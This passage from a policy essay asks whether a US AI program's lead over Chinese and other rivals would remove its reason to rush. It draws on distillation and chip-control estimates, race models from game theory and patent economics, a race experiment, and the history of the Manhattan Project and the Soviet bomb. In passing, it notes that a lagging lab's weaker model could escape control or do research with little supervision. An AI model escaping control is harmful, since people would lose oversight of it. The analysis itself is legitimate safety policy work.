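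$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln(2^{12/8}\times 2)}\approx 1.3\ \text{years}$$

Followers can catch up much faster than this when a method is new. DeepSeek released R1 only months after o1, and Epoch AI estimates that it trained R1 with about a tenth of the computing power behind o1, although Epoch's figure for o1 is speculative. DeepSeek had the advantage of knowing that reasoning models worked, and early versions of a method usually have many inefficiencies that are easy to fix. A program that paused just after a breakthrough might therefore lose its lead faster than the long-run trend suggests.

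More recent work suggests that small developers gain less from efficiency improvements than the average implies. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They could account for less than a hundredfold gain from innovations at small scale. Most of the improvement they could explain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with computing power, and progress for small models had been far slower than researchers had assumed.

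A well-equipped program would have an advantage over startups, which train at too small a scale to get most of the gains from more efficient methods. It would have less of an advantage over a large Chinese laboratory, which trains at a scale where most of those gains are available. The program could keep its own efficiency methods secret, but it couldn't stop outsiders from finding other methods. Controls on chips would still help, because a developer needs chips both to find better methods and to use them.

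### What secrecy would cost

A program that sold no access and published nothing would cut off most new distillation and make its methods harder to reconstruct. It would also lose the income that helps laboratories pay for chips, and taxpayers would have to replace it. Businesses, hospitals and scientists would lose the use of its best models, and independent researchers could no longer look for faults in them. Losing that scrutiny might be the most serious loss for a program that paused to make its models safer.

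The program could avoid some of these losses. Toner argues that companies can disclose the results of safety tests, the goals they train models to pursue, their reasons for thinking a model is safe and how much of their research AI does, all with little risk to trade secrets. Information too sensitive for the public could go to the government or to auditors working inside the laboratory. The AI Futures Project proposes publishing the code and results of safety research by default, with exceptions for code that would reveal how a model is built.

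As another compromise, the program could sell only models that were at least six months old. Customers would still have something useful, and distillers would have a weaker model to learn from. The program would earn less, and some customers might prefer an outsider's newer model. During a pause, however, the program's best model would eventually become six months old, so the program would have to extend the delay or let outsiders distill from it.

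If the United States cut off access to its models years before a pause, its lead might grow at first, but Chinese laboratories would have time to replace what they had lost. They would then depend less on American work when the pause began, and would slow down less. CNAS notes that China has a less developed industry than the United States for supplying expert-written data and training tasks, which may be why its laboratories rely on American models for them. The Zyphra researcher thinks China has enough experts to build such an industry quickly if necessary.

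### Chips and the proposals to hold the lead

Chips affect nearly every route, because a follower needs them to run its own experiments, train on distilled data or run a stolen model. IFP estimates that the United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but that the American advantage in computing power available for use is only about tenfold. It attributes the smaller advantage to approved sales of American chips, smuggling, foreign factories that make chips for suspected Chinese front companies, and cloud services that rent out chips abroad.

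The White House says Moonshot used the last of these for Kimi K3. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that the White House accused the company of using banned American chips in Thailand and data taken illicitly from American laboratories to train the model. Anthropic explains that American export law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to extend the law to remote use, but the bill had not passed the Senate by May.

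Small changes in how export controls are enforced can have a large effect on the US lead in computing power. Astral Codex Ten reports an earlier IFP projection that, without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026. Smuggling at its usual rate would reduce that to 10 times as much, and sales of advanced chips to China could reduce it to about twice as much. The bureau responsible for preventing smuggling had a budget of only about $50 million a year.

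IFP's August proposals would restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment as well as chips, require chips to report their location, and let American companies share information about distillers without fear of antitrust suits. Laboratories merged into a single program would not need the antitrust exemption to share information with each other. IFP thinks tighter controls could raise the American advantage in computing power to well over a hundredfold and add several months to the lead. In its best case, which also assumes less distillation, the lead would be more than two years.

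That best case looks optimistic. Adding the seven months from stopping distillation to the present eight months gives 15, so the chip controls would have to add more than nine months to bring the total above two years. The increase in computing power is also uncertain. Anthropic's *2028* paper cites a study in which stronger restrictions would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, far below a hundred times. The studies may assume different controls and dates, but the lead a program could expect depends heavily on which estimate is more accurate.

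Anthropic's hope of a 12-to-24-month lead depends on similar measures. It has a commercial interest in them because they would weaken competitors that offer cheaper models. The measures may still be sound, and IFP also supports them, but Anthropic's interest is a reason to seek independent evidence of how many months they would add to the lead.

Chip controls would also take time to work, because a ban on new sales would affect Chinese laboratories only as their existing chips wore out or became too few. A government that wanted a longer pause in 2028 would need to tighten controls well before then.

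### China's own resources

Chinese laboratories also make their own advances. Epoch AI cites two of DeepSeek's inventions as signs of excellent research judgment: a way to reduce the memory a model uses and a method of reinforcement learning that takes less compute. Toner warned the Senate against basing policy on the assumption that Chinese progress comes only from theft.

Chips are China's main weakness. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, was projected to produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to an analysis cited by Anthropic. Astral Codex Ten reports that China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. Epoch AI thinks the gap in AI is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years but is less sure about the longer term. Other things being equal, China would therefore be less able to catch up during a pause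 in 2027 than during one in the 2030s.

Chinese experts also see the American accusations differently. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that the distillation debate has let the United States turn its domestic policy agenda into diplomatic action abroad. It cites a Reuters report that the State Department had told its diplomats to publicize the alleged theft. If Beijing sees action against distillation mainly as an attempt to hold China back, such action could make a joint pause harder to negotiate.

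China has also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, AsiaOne reported in October 2026 in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, and offers simpler licensing for other open-source exports. American startups could therefore keep learning from China's open-weight models. If Beijing later dropped the exemption, those startups would lose access to some of the best models they learn from, and the American program would find it harder to tell how far behind the Chinese laboratories were.

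## When a lead removes the reason to rush

Even if rivals would need a year to catch up, a program might still rush if its leaders could not tolerate a rival winning. Game theorists and economists have studied how large a lead must be before the leader can risk being careful. The best-known model for AI is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report that a journal published in 2016.

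### How hostility sets the lead

In this model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a *capability*, which is how well it would do in the race without precautions, and chooses a *safety level* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

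*Enmity* is how much a team minds a rival winning. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity. A team with an enmity of 0.4 therefore regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021, *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*). The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

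Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by $\Delta$. The leader's safety level $s$ then depends on what the runner-up would do.

1. To win, the runner-up must make up the difference by taking fewer precautions, so its safety level has to be just below $s-\Delta$.
2. Winning that way is worth about $s-\Delta$ to the runner-up, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster.
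3. Letting the leader win is worth $s(1-e)$, where $e$ is the runner-up's enmity.
4. The runner-up therefore holds back if $s(1-e)\ge s-\Delta$, which simplifies to $s\le \Delta/e$.

The leader chooses the highest safety level at which the runner-up still holds back:

$$s=\min\left(1,\ \frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule. The leader can take full precautions only if its lead is at least as large as the runner-up's enmity.

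In this model, one unit of lead is the ground a team loses by taking full precautions instead of none. If full precautions would take 12 months, roughly the minimum in the plans for a careful program, the leader needs a lead of 12 months times the enmity. This lead is catch-up time, because it has to cover the months the leader spends on safety while the rival keeps going.

| Runner-up's enmity | Lead needed for full precautions | Risk of disaster with a six-month lead |
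|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.4 months | none |
| 0.4 | 4.8 months | none |
| 0.7 | 8.4 months | 29% |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 50% |

A leader who is six months ahead of a fairly friendly runner-up, with an enmity of 0.4, can take full precautions. If the leader spends the full 12 months on safety, the runner-up can win by spending just under six. But that would give the runner-up only a 50% chance of success, which it values at 0.5, while it values a safe victory for the leader at 0.6. So the runner-up holds back.

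A fully hostile runner-up, with an enmity of 1, gets nothing from the leader's success. It would accept almost any risk of disaster for a chance to win, so the leader can spend only six months on safety and runs a 50% risk. To take full precautions, the leader needs a 12-month lead, which is long enough to win even if the runner-up takes no precautions.

A lead at least as long as the delay from safety work therefore removes the reason to rush, whoever the rival is. A shorter lead does so only if the rival would rather see the program succeed than take a large risk itself.

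The lead needed depends on how dangerous the rival thinks the technology is. In the model, all teams agree about the danger, but a real runner-up might think skipping precautions is only half as risky as it is. Extending the algebra to this case doubles the lead needed against the friendly runner-up, from 4.8 months to 9.6. The program would then have to convince its rivals of the danger or plan for a lead of nearly the full 12 months.

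The program could also try to make its victory less threatening. Bova and colleagues study a promise by every competitor to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. If the winner would give away half, and a fully hostile rival considered those donations 40% as bad as a disaster, the rival's effective enmity would fall from 1 to 0.625, and the lead needed would fall from 12 months to 7.5. Such a promise is hard to trust, because a company with profits that large might be powerful enough to break it, and a government with superhuman AI could break it even more easily.

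### When knowing the gap makes things worse

Surprisingly, more information about capabilities can also raise the risk of disaster in the model. In one example, two fully hostile teams have capabilities that could differ by up to twice the amount that full precautions would set a team back. The risk is zero if neither team knows its own or the other's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both.

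A team that doesn't know how it compares with its rivals has little to gain from a small cut in safety, because one rarely decides the race. When capabilities are public, two closely matched teams know that a small cut would decide it, so each has a reason to cut safety further than the other. But these percentages are averages over every possible lead. If everyone could see that the program was 12 months ahead, it could take full precautions and the risk would be zero.

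More teams make a close race more likely. If fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities, and those capabilities differ by no more than a team would lose by taking full precautions, the average risk is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge is the most helpful way to reduce their number. A merger does less good if the remaining outsiders are close behind, because the leader's safety level depends only on how close the nearest one is.

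The teams in this model choose their safety levels once and cannot respond to each other afterward. Real developers can speed up when a rival does, which changes the value of information. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), studies how uncertainty about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety.

### Whether a follower would give up

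Economists have studied a similar problem in patent races, where firms compete to make a discovery first. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that even a tiny head start can make a follower give up. Suppose a patent is worth pursuing for one firm alone, but two firms would both lose money if they kept competing. Each firm's chance of a discovery grows with its experience, so the firm that started first is always more likely to succeed. It will also be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even with a rival. The follower quits at once because it can see that it would have to quit eventually.

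This result holds only if the follower cannot overtake the leader. If research has two stages, a follower has a reason to continue because it might get lucky, finish the first stage before the leader and become the favorite. Fudenberg and colleagues found that firms in such races can compete hard when they are nearly level, but a firm that falls far enough behind drops out. Competition also returns if firms see each other's progress only after a delay, because a follower can catch up before the leader responds.

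AI seems much closer to the second kind of race. A new method, such as the one behind reasoning models, can let a follower skip some of the leader's work. Laboratories also keep finished models private for months. Followers can earn money without winning, and a government can fund a laboratory that loses money. A program that is six months ahead shouldn't expect strong rivals to give up.

A follower that did give up could also come back. Fudenberg and colleagues assume that a firm that stops research leaves the race for good, but a government that stopped funding a hopeless AI project could restart it if it learned that the American program had paused.

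Other patent-race models show how a lead affects the leader's effort. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) shows that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that any effect of competition on the winner is limited to the first stage. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) adds luck. In that model, the leader works harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) similarly finds that both firms work harder once the follower catches up.

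These results support the idea that a wide gap eases the pressure to rush, but people don't behave closely in line with the models. *Racing with uncertainty* (Zizzo, 2002) tested the 1987 model in a laboratory and found that the gap between competitors mostly did not affect investment as predicted. Leaders invested no more than followers who were only moderately behind, and competition did not fade as the gap widened. Patent-race models also leave out disasters, so a firm that eases off in them is saving money. Nothing ensures that an AI program would use the relief for safety.

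### Why the pressure peaks near the end

A lead that removes the program's reason to rush early on may not be enough during takeoff, when the prize is close. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which competitors can go faster by ignoring safety, at the risk of a setback that wipes out their gains. Competitors tend to copy the most successful strategies. Safe strategies do well when the final prize is far away, because the income from each step matters more. If the prize is near and very large, speed matters most, and unsafe strategies take over unless the risk of a setback is very high.

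Suppose that ignoring safety makes development 50% faster. In a short race, competitors as a group are better off being safe whenever the risk of a setback is above 33%, but individual competitors keep moving toward unsafe development until the risk is above 78%. Han and colleagues see a role for regulation between those figures, where competition leaves everyone worse off. Below 33%, they find that regulation would do more harm than good, although a 30% risk would be acceptable only if the setback were much milder than human extinction.

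In the model in *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, firms also compete more vigorously in the later stages of innovation, and tied players in Zizzo's experiment invested more as they neared the end. A program that planned to save its whole lead for late takeoff would be relying on its restraint when it was most tempted to hurry.

### Competing laboratories and a common rule

Gan, whose model of leaders and followers produced the catch-up times above, has also modeled three equally capable laboratories competing for commercial leadership. If a catastrophe happens at any of them, all three lose everything. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to put into capability research, and arriving earlier improves its chance of winning.

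A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total danger by enough to make up for what it loses. With $N$ laboratories, the reduction has to be at least

$$Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi$$

Here $r$ is how much less a reward is worth if it comes a month later, $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's total value, and $\kappa$ measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning. The first term includes $N$ because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it creates. With Gan's values, the total is about 8.3% a month, of which the prize accounts for 7.5 points. A rule that set the same pace for all three laboratories would require a reduction of only 0.25%, because delaying everyone would not change anyone's chance of winning.

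| What the laboratories do | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three race | 18 months | 75% |
| Three race, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| Three follow the best common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| Three follow a common rule that adds at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| Only two laboratories exist, and they race | 28 months | 53% |

The first row uses the AI Futures Project's figures, and Gan chose $\kappa$ so that racing laboratories would go at that speed, so only the comparison with the other cases is a result of the model. The 69-month rule is close to a halt because it allows only 0.06% of computing power for capability research.

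One laboratory that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule that binds all three. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut research from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement from that rule. A merged program that slows down while strong outsiders continue is in a similar position, although its rivals would start further behind than Gan's.

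Gan does not work out how a lead changes a laboratory's incentive to hurry, but the same formulas can show it. For a laboratory with one rival, if $p$ is its chance of winning and the prize is worth three times what each laboratory keeps regardless, arriving a month earlier raises its expected payoff by

$$\kappa\,\frac{3p(1-p)}{3p+1}$$

before counting the added danger and the benefit of being paid sooner. Keeping Gan's value of $\kappa$ gives these results:

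| Lead over the one rival | Chance of winning the prize | Gain from arriving a month earlier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2.3% |
| 6 months | 61% | 1.9% |
| 1 year | 71% | 1.5% |
| 2 years | 86% | 0.8% |

A one-year lead weakens the incentive to hurry by about a third, and a two-year lead by about two thirds. The incentive never disappears entirely, as it can in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where the leader always wins if the runner-up holds back. If a leader could still lose for reasons it can't foresee, it benefits from every extra month of lead. The exact fractions depend on $\kappa$, which nobody has measured.

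### Slowing down when rivals can respond

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms could slow down without government help. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any time and respond to the other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace, slower than AI can advance, and the danger depends on how far the best AI is ahead of safety knowledge. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

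Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate $\alpha$, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate $\beta$, and safety advances at a fraction $g$ of full racing speed. The outcome depends on the danger of racing, expressed as a steady rate of disaster $\lambda$:

- If $\lambda<(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, both firms race, and they cannot sustain a lasting joint slowdown.
- If $\lambda$ is between $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$, racing and slowing down are both stable, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects of the other.
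- If $\lambda>(1-g)\alpha$, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival always races, so constant racing is no longer stable.

In the slowdown that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the follower races until it catches up, while the leader pauses or moves at the pace of safety research, sometimes after a last sprint. Once the firms are level, both go at the safe pace. The leader gives up its entire lead and still avoids a race, because the follower also fears a disaster. A long lead is therefore unnecessary if both sides see the danger as high and trust each other to respond sensibly.

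In the middle case, the leader's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In one example, the leader is slightly ahead and its rival keeps racing. Slowing down would give the leader a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 for racing immediately. The loss is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to make the leader race. If the leader expected the rival to slow down after catching up, the leader would do better to slow down too.

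Secrecy makes this cooperation harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see each other's models only after a delay. If safety research moves at half speed and the delay is six months, a firm that secretly races gains three months of full-speed progress before its rival finds out. When danger is in the middle range and never becomes too high, a slowdown lasts only if the delay is short enough. Delays of six months or more happen, as with GPT-4. An outside evaluator with access to unreleased models, such as METR, could shorten these delays.

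Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases danger, but Fudenberg and Koh found that it helps. The second result seems more relevant to a program and its rivals, because they would watch and respond to each other for years. Public information would still be risky if it revealed that a hostile rival was almost level, since the program could then conclude that it had no time for safety.

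### How people behave in a small race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online and analyzed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs. Each person played a company racing against one other. In every round, players chose either Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and usually earned more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

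The company that was further ahead at the end won a prize worth £2. Only a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. For a winner who had always chosen Unsafe, the chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitudes to risk would predict their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

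The researchers drew their main findings from exploratory analyses they did afterward. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. This is the experiment's strongest result, but it is sensitive to the method. In the statistical model the researchers had registered beforehand, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

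The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 26%. This result was barely significant, and it lost significance when the researchers left out each player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were if anything more likely to choose it again. These results are hard to interpret partly because Unsafe moves are faster, so players who prefer them tend to end up ahead.

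The experiment therefore gives modest support to the idea that a lead makes people more careful, but only when both sides have already been careful. It gives somewhat stronger support to the idea that recklessness spreads. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their results do not establish cause and effect. The stakes also differed from those a government would face, since the players risked a small sum of their own money rather than other people's lives.

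### What each group of outsiders could take

A rival puts more pressure on the program when the program has more to lose if the rival wins. In Gan's model, the prize is commercial leadership, and removing the contest for it lengthens takeoff from 18 months to 55. A program funded by taxes would likewise have less reason to rush against rivals who could only outsell it. If the program depended on sales to pay for its chips, the commercial pressure would return.

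Startups are mostly rivals of this kind. A very successful one would take customers and perhaps researchers from the program, but its founders would probably prefer a safe government AI to a disaster. If their enmity were 0.2, the program would need a lead of only 2.4 months. A startup could become a more serious threat if it came close to building superhuman AI, but the government could then take over the startup or limit its computing power. The same applies to a large American company left out of the merger, such as Meta. If the government lacked the legal authority or the will to act, the program would have to stay ahead of that company too.

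Open-weight developers cannot keep an advantage once they publish it. Gan finds that if all competing laboratories published all their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. A secret government program would not take part. In practice, open-weight developers also publish their models after a delay and keep some methods private. The developers themselves would be less of a threat to the program than a hostile government with enough chips to build on what they published.

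Losing to a foreign laboratory backed by a powerful government could be much worse. If China had superhuman AI first, it might gain a lasting military advantage, which American officials would probably consider far worse than losing a market. Chinese officials may feel the same about an American victory. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the runner-up's enmity determines how careful the leader can be, so Beijing's fear of the program matters as much as Washington's fear of Beijing. If Beijing's enmity were 0.9, the program would need a lead of almost 11 months. Laboratories in allied countries, such as Mistral AI in France, would probably require a much shorter lead.

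A Chinese company acting for itself may be closer to a startup than to a hostile state. Moonshot and Z.ai want customers, and neither could take military power from the United States without the Chinese government. But the program's officials would struggle to tell how closely such a company was working with the state, and they would probably prepare for the worse case. The models assume that each side knows what the other wants, so they may understate how much mistrust would add to the pressure to rush.

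### Followers who keep cutting corners

A long lead can remove the program's reason to rush without removing the outsiders' reasons. In the example with a fully hostile runner-up six months behind, the leader takes half the possible precautions and the runner-up takes none. In the slowdown that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the follower races at full speed until it catches up. They treat this as harmless because they assume only the most advanced model creates danger, but a weaker model could still escape control or help someone build a weapon.

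Followers may also choose riskier research. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, a follower is more likely than a leader to choose an uncertain path over a steady one that takes the same effort on average. A follower that expects to lose on the steady path has less to lose from a gamble. The model covers only the risk that research fails, not the risk that an AI causes harm. But a laboratory that is far behind might accept both, for example by letting its AI systems do research with little supervision.

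It is unclear whether a longer lead makes this better or worse. Some followers might give up, as in the patent races, while others might take larger risks to catch up. Evidence from real laboratories is limited. Kimi K2.5's weak safeguards are consistent with a follower saving time on safety, but Moonshot may simply have cared less about safeguards.

The program's own behavior could influence followers. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players were more likely to choose Safe when their opponent had just done so. Some followers might respond similarly if the program let outsiders verify its precautions, but they would have no reason to believe it had slowed down if it did so in secret.

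## What leaders did with their lead in earlier races

The Manhattan Project, the best-known case of a government racing a rival, is evidence against the idea that a wide lead makes a program less hasty. Its leaders learned eight months before the first atomic bomb test that Germany was far behind, but the project did not slow down. The next few years, when only the United States had the bomb, fit the idea somewhat better.

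### How the project lost its rival

In August 1939, Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb. For *“Always” the target?*, Makhijani (1995) interviewed surviving project scientists and found that they had joined above all because Germany had first-rate physicists and Hitler might get the bomb first. Even so, the American effort was small for three years. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts its cost up to September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge, at $15 million. Over the next three years, the project spent more than a hundred times as much.

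According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, German officials had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, and they never built an industrial program. The Americans therefore ran most of their crash program against a rival that had dropped out. They could perhaps have found this out sooner. Ord thinks it surprising that the United States and Britain spied so little on the German program when fear of it was a key motive for their own.

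The evidence came from the Alsos mission, an intelligence team that followed the Allied armies across Europe. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, recalled in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* that documents the team found in Strasbourg in November 1944 proved that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in reactor research. Makhijani concludes that the discovery made no difference to the project. According to SparkNotes, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, remembered that its physicists worked hardest in the months after Germany's surrender.

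Some of the scientists may not have known about the discovery, or may not have trusted it. In a June 1945 statement reproduced by Grimm Gallery, a group of them wrote that they had lived "in constant apprehension" of German achievements until the last day of the European war. Groves compartmentalized information, so a lead that his intelligence officers could see did little to calm the people in the laboratories.

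The physicist Joseph Rotblat did leave the bomb project. In *Rotblat Account*, he describes a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then American allies. When it became evident late that year that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, Rotblat asked to go home to Britain. Security officers produced a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with atomic secrets. Their chief conceded that the file was worthless but forbade Rotblat to tell colleagues why he was leaving. Rotblat sailed on Christmas Eve. According to Holdren's *Retrospective*, nobody else left on moral grounds once the German threat had gone.

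### Why the work continued

Rotblat later asked why the others had stayed. The most common answer was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He believed most of them were content to let others decide how to use their work.

Officials worried instead that Congress would investigate the program if it failed. The program had cost $1.83 billion by August 1945, and Ord calculates that it spent half of this in 1944, so it had spent most of the money before anyone reached Strasbourg. Jack Madigan, a War Department official, predicted that Congress would not investigate the project if it succeeded, but would investigate nothing else if it failed. In March 1945, James Byrnes, who ran the Office of War Mobilization, warned Roosevelt to expect "relentless investigation and criticism" after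 a failure.

The project also had more than one target. Makhijani describes a meeting in May 1943 at which senior planners favored dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet, partly because the Japanese would learn less than the Germans from a bomb that failed to explode. The scientists he interviewed had not known about this. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whom the museum quotes, sees a gradual shift from building a deterrent to building a first-strike weapon. Byers (2002) writes in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* that by then, fear about the postwar world was replacing fear of Germany among some scientists.

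A lead over one rival therefore removed only one of several reasons to hurry. An AI program set up to beat China might likewise continue at full speed after learning that China was far behind, if its managers had promised Congress results and its researchers wanted to see what the next model could do.

The case is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the war with Japan was a good reason to hurry even without a rival bomb. It is also unclear how a slower project would have used the extra time. More months in the laboratory might make an AI system safer, but the main danger from the bomb lay in what governments would do with it, and reducing that danger called for diplomacy.

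Some scientists wanted to use the lead cautiously, but they had little say. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr proposed telling the Soviets about the bomb before using it, hoping to avoid an arms race. Ord reports that Bohr persuaded Roosevelt but that Churchill rejected the idea outright. In July 1945, the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 others petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb before Japan had a chance to surrender on clear terms. The petition had to go through Byrnes, who opposed it, and Truman never saw it. Groves fired many of the signers.

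### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

The American nuclear monopoly lasted until 29 August 1949, about four years after the first American test. Throughout that time, the government tried to estimate how much longer it would last. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) traces the forecasts by the CIA and its predecessor, and one by Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee.

| Date of forecast | When the Soviets would have a bomb | Time actually left |
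|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | between 1950 and 1953 | 34 months |
| December 1947 | probably not before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 | 20 months |
| July 1948 | most probably mid-1953 | 14 months |
| July 1948 (British) | by January 1951 | 13 months |
| 24 August 1949 | most probably mid-1953 | 5 days |

In July 1948, the CIA expected the US nuclear monopoly to last about five more years, but it lasted little more than one. The forecast, reproduced in the Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, called mid-1950 the earliest date "remotely possible" for a Soviet bomb. That was ten months too late, so even planning for the worst case would not have been enough. The most accurate forecast, January 1950, came from a rough calculation in June 1947 that assumed the Soviets would from then on move as fast as the Americans had. Steury observes that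 the analysts' forecasts became more precise but less accurate as they did more work.

The analysts' main mistake was to conclude that a uranium shortage would hold the Soviets back. The United States had ore that was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore was often only 1 to 2% uranium. By the end of the war, the Americans and British also controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore. But the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

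Analysts had evidence of this at the time. A source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of purified calcium a month. The United States made only three to five tons of calcium a year. Calcium that pure had no use except in extracting uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough for up to 60 tons of uranium. The analysts calculated that this implied two large reactors, but they decided that Soviet ore could not supply them and left their estimate of the ore unchanged.

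They also discounted spying, although the Soviets obtained some 10,000 typed pages on the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, described the design to them in detail. According to Ord, the usual estimate is that spying saved the Soviets one to two years. Without it they would have had a bomb in 1950 or 1951, still two years or more before the CIA's most probable date. Spying therefore explains at most about half of the error. The Soviets also had German scientists, a published American report on the project and, after Hiroshima, the certainty that a bomb would work.

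These leaks carried key ideas to other countries between two months and two years after the breakthroughs. Ord concludes that an AI laboratory that left safety work until just before it built a very powerful system would have almost no lead left in which to do it. That may understate the lead, because the Soviets still needed four years after the war to build the plants that turned those ideas into a bomb, and AI developers similarly need data centers. But Ord's advice to do the safety work early is still sound, since the American government had no idea when its own lead would run out.

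### What the United States did when the monopoly ended

The American nuclear monopoly did not lead to international control of the bomb. Early proposals failed because of American indifference and Stalin's distrust. Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, argues that the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked what they would do with the bomb once they had no rival, and that supporters of an AI race should answer the same question. If the United States got AGI a year before China, it could sabotage China's program, share the technology, or enjoy the economic growth until China caught up. The mathematician John von Neumann favored attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. Gwern thinks that this might in theory have preserved the monopoly, but that nobody was ever going to do it.

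The monopoly did coincide with some restraint on the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that uses nuclear fusion. Scientists had considered it during the war, but the United States still had no all-out program to build one when the Soviets tested their first atomic bomb. An interim US network for detecting foreign tests had begun routine operation in the spring of 1949, shortly before the Soviet test, according to the National Security Archive. The government learned of the test within weeks, even though forecasts of its date had been wrong by years.

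That October, the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, chaired by Oppenheimer, met to consider an all-out program to build a fusion bomb. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* quotes his later testimony that all of them opposed it. He signed a statement that such a bomb "should never be produced". Truman overruled them in January 1950, and the United States tested a fusion device in 1952.

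This episode is the best historical support for the idea that a lead reduces racing, because the rush began when the lead disappeared, much as some patent-race models predict. The advisers had heard the same news and still recommended restraint, so the reaction was not inevitable. But their advice was much harder for a president to accept once the Soviets had a bomb.

Later in the decade, the United States was ahead but hurried because it believed it was behind. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap". According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), the rush to close this imaginary gap brought ICBMs sooner and left presidents only minutes to decide how to respond to a warning of attack. The Army and Navy doubted that the gap existed, but officials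 sidelined their objections. The United States had now overestimated Germany, underestimated the Soviet bomb and overestimated Soviet missiles.

### How long leads have lasted

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compiled the dates at which different countries acquired strategic technologies. Ord adapted part of the table:

| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China |
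|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 1952 | 1960 | 1964 |
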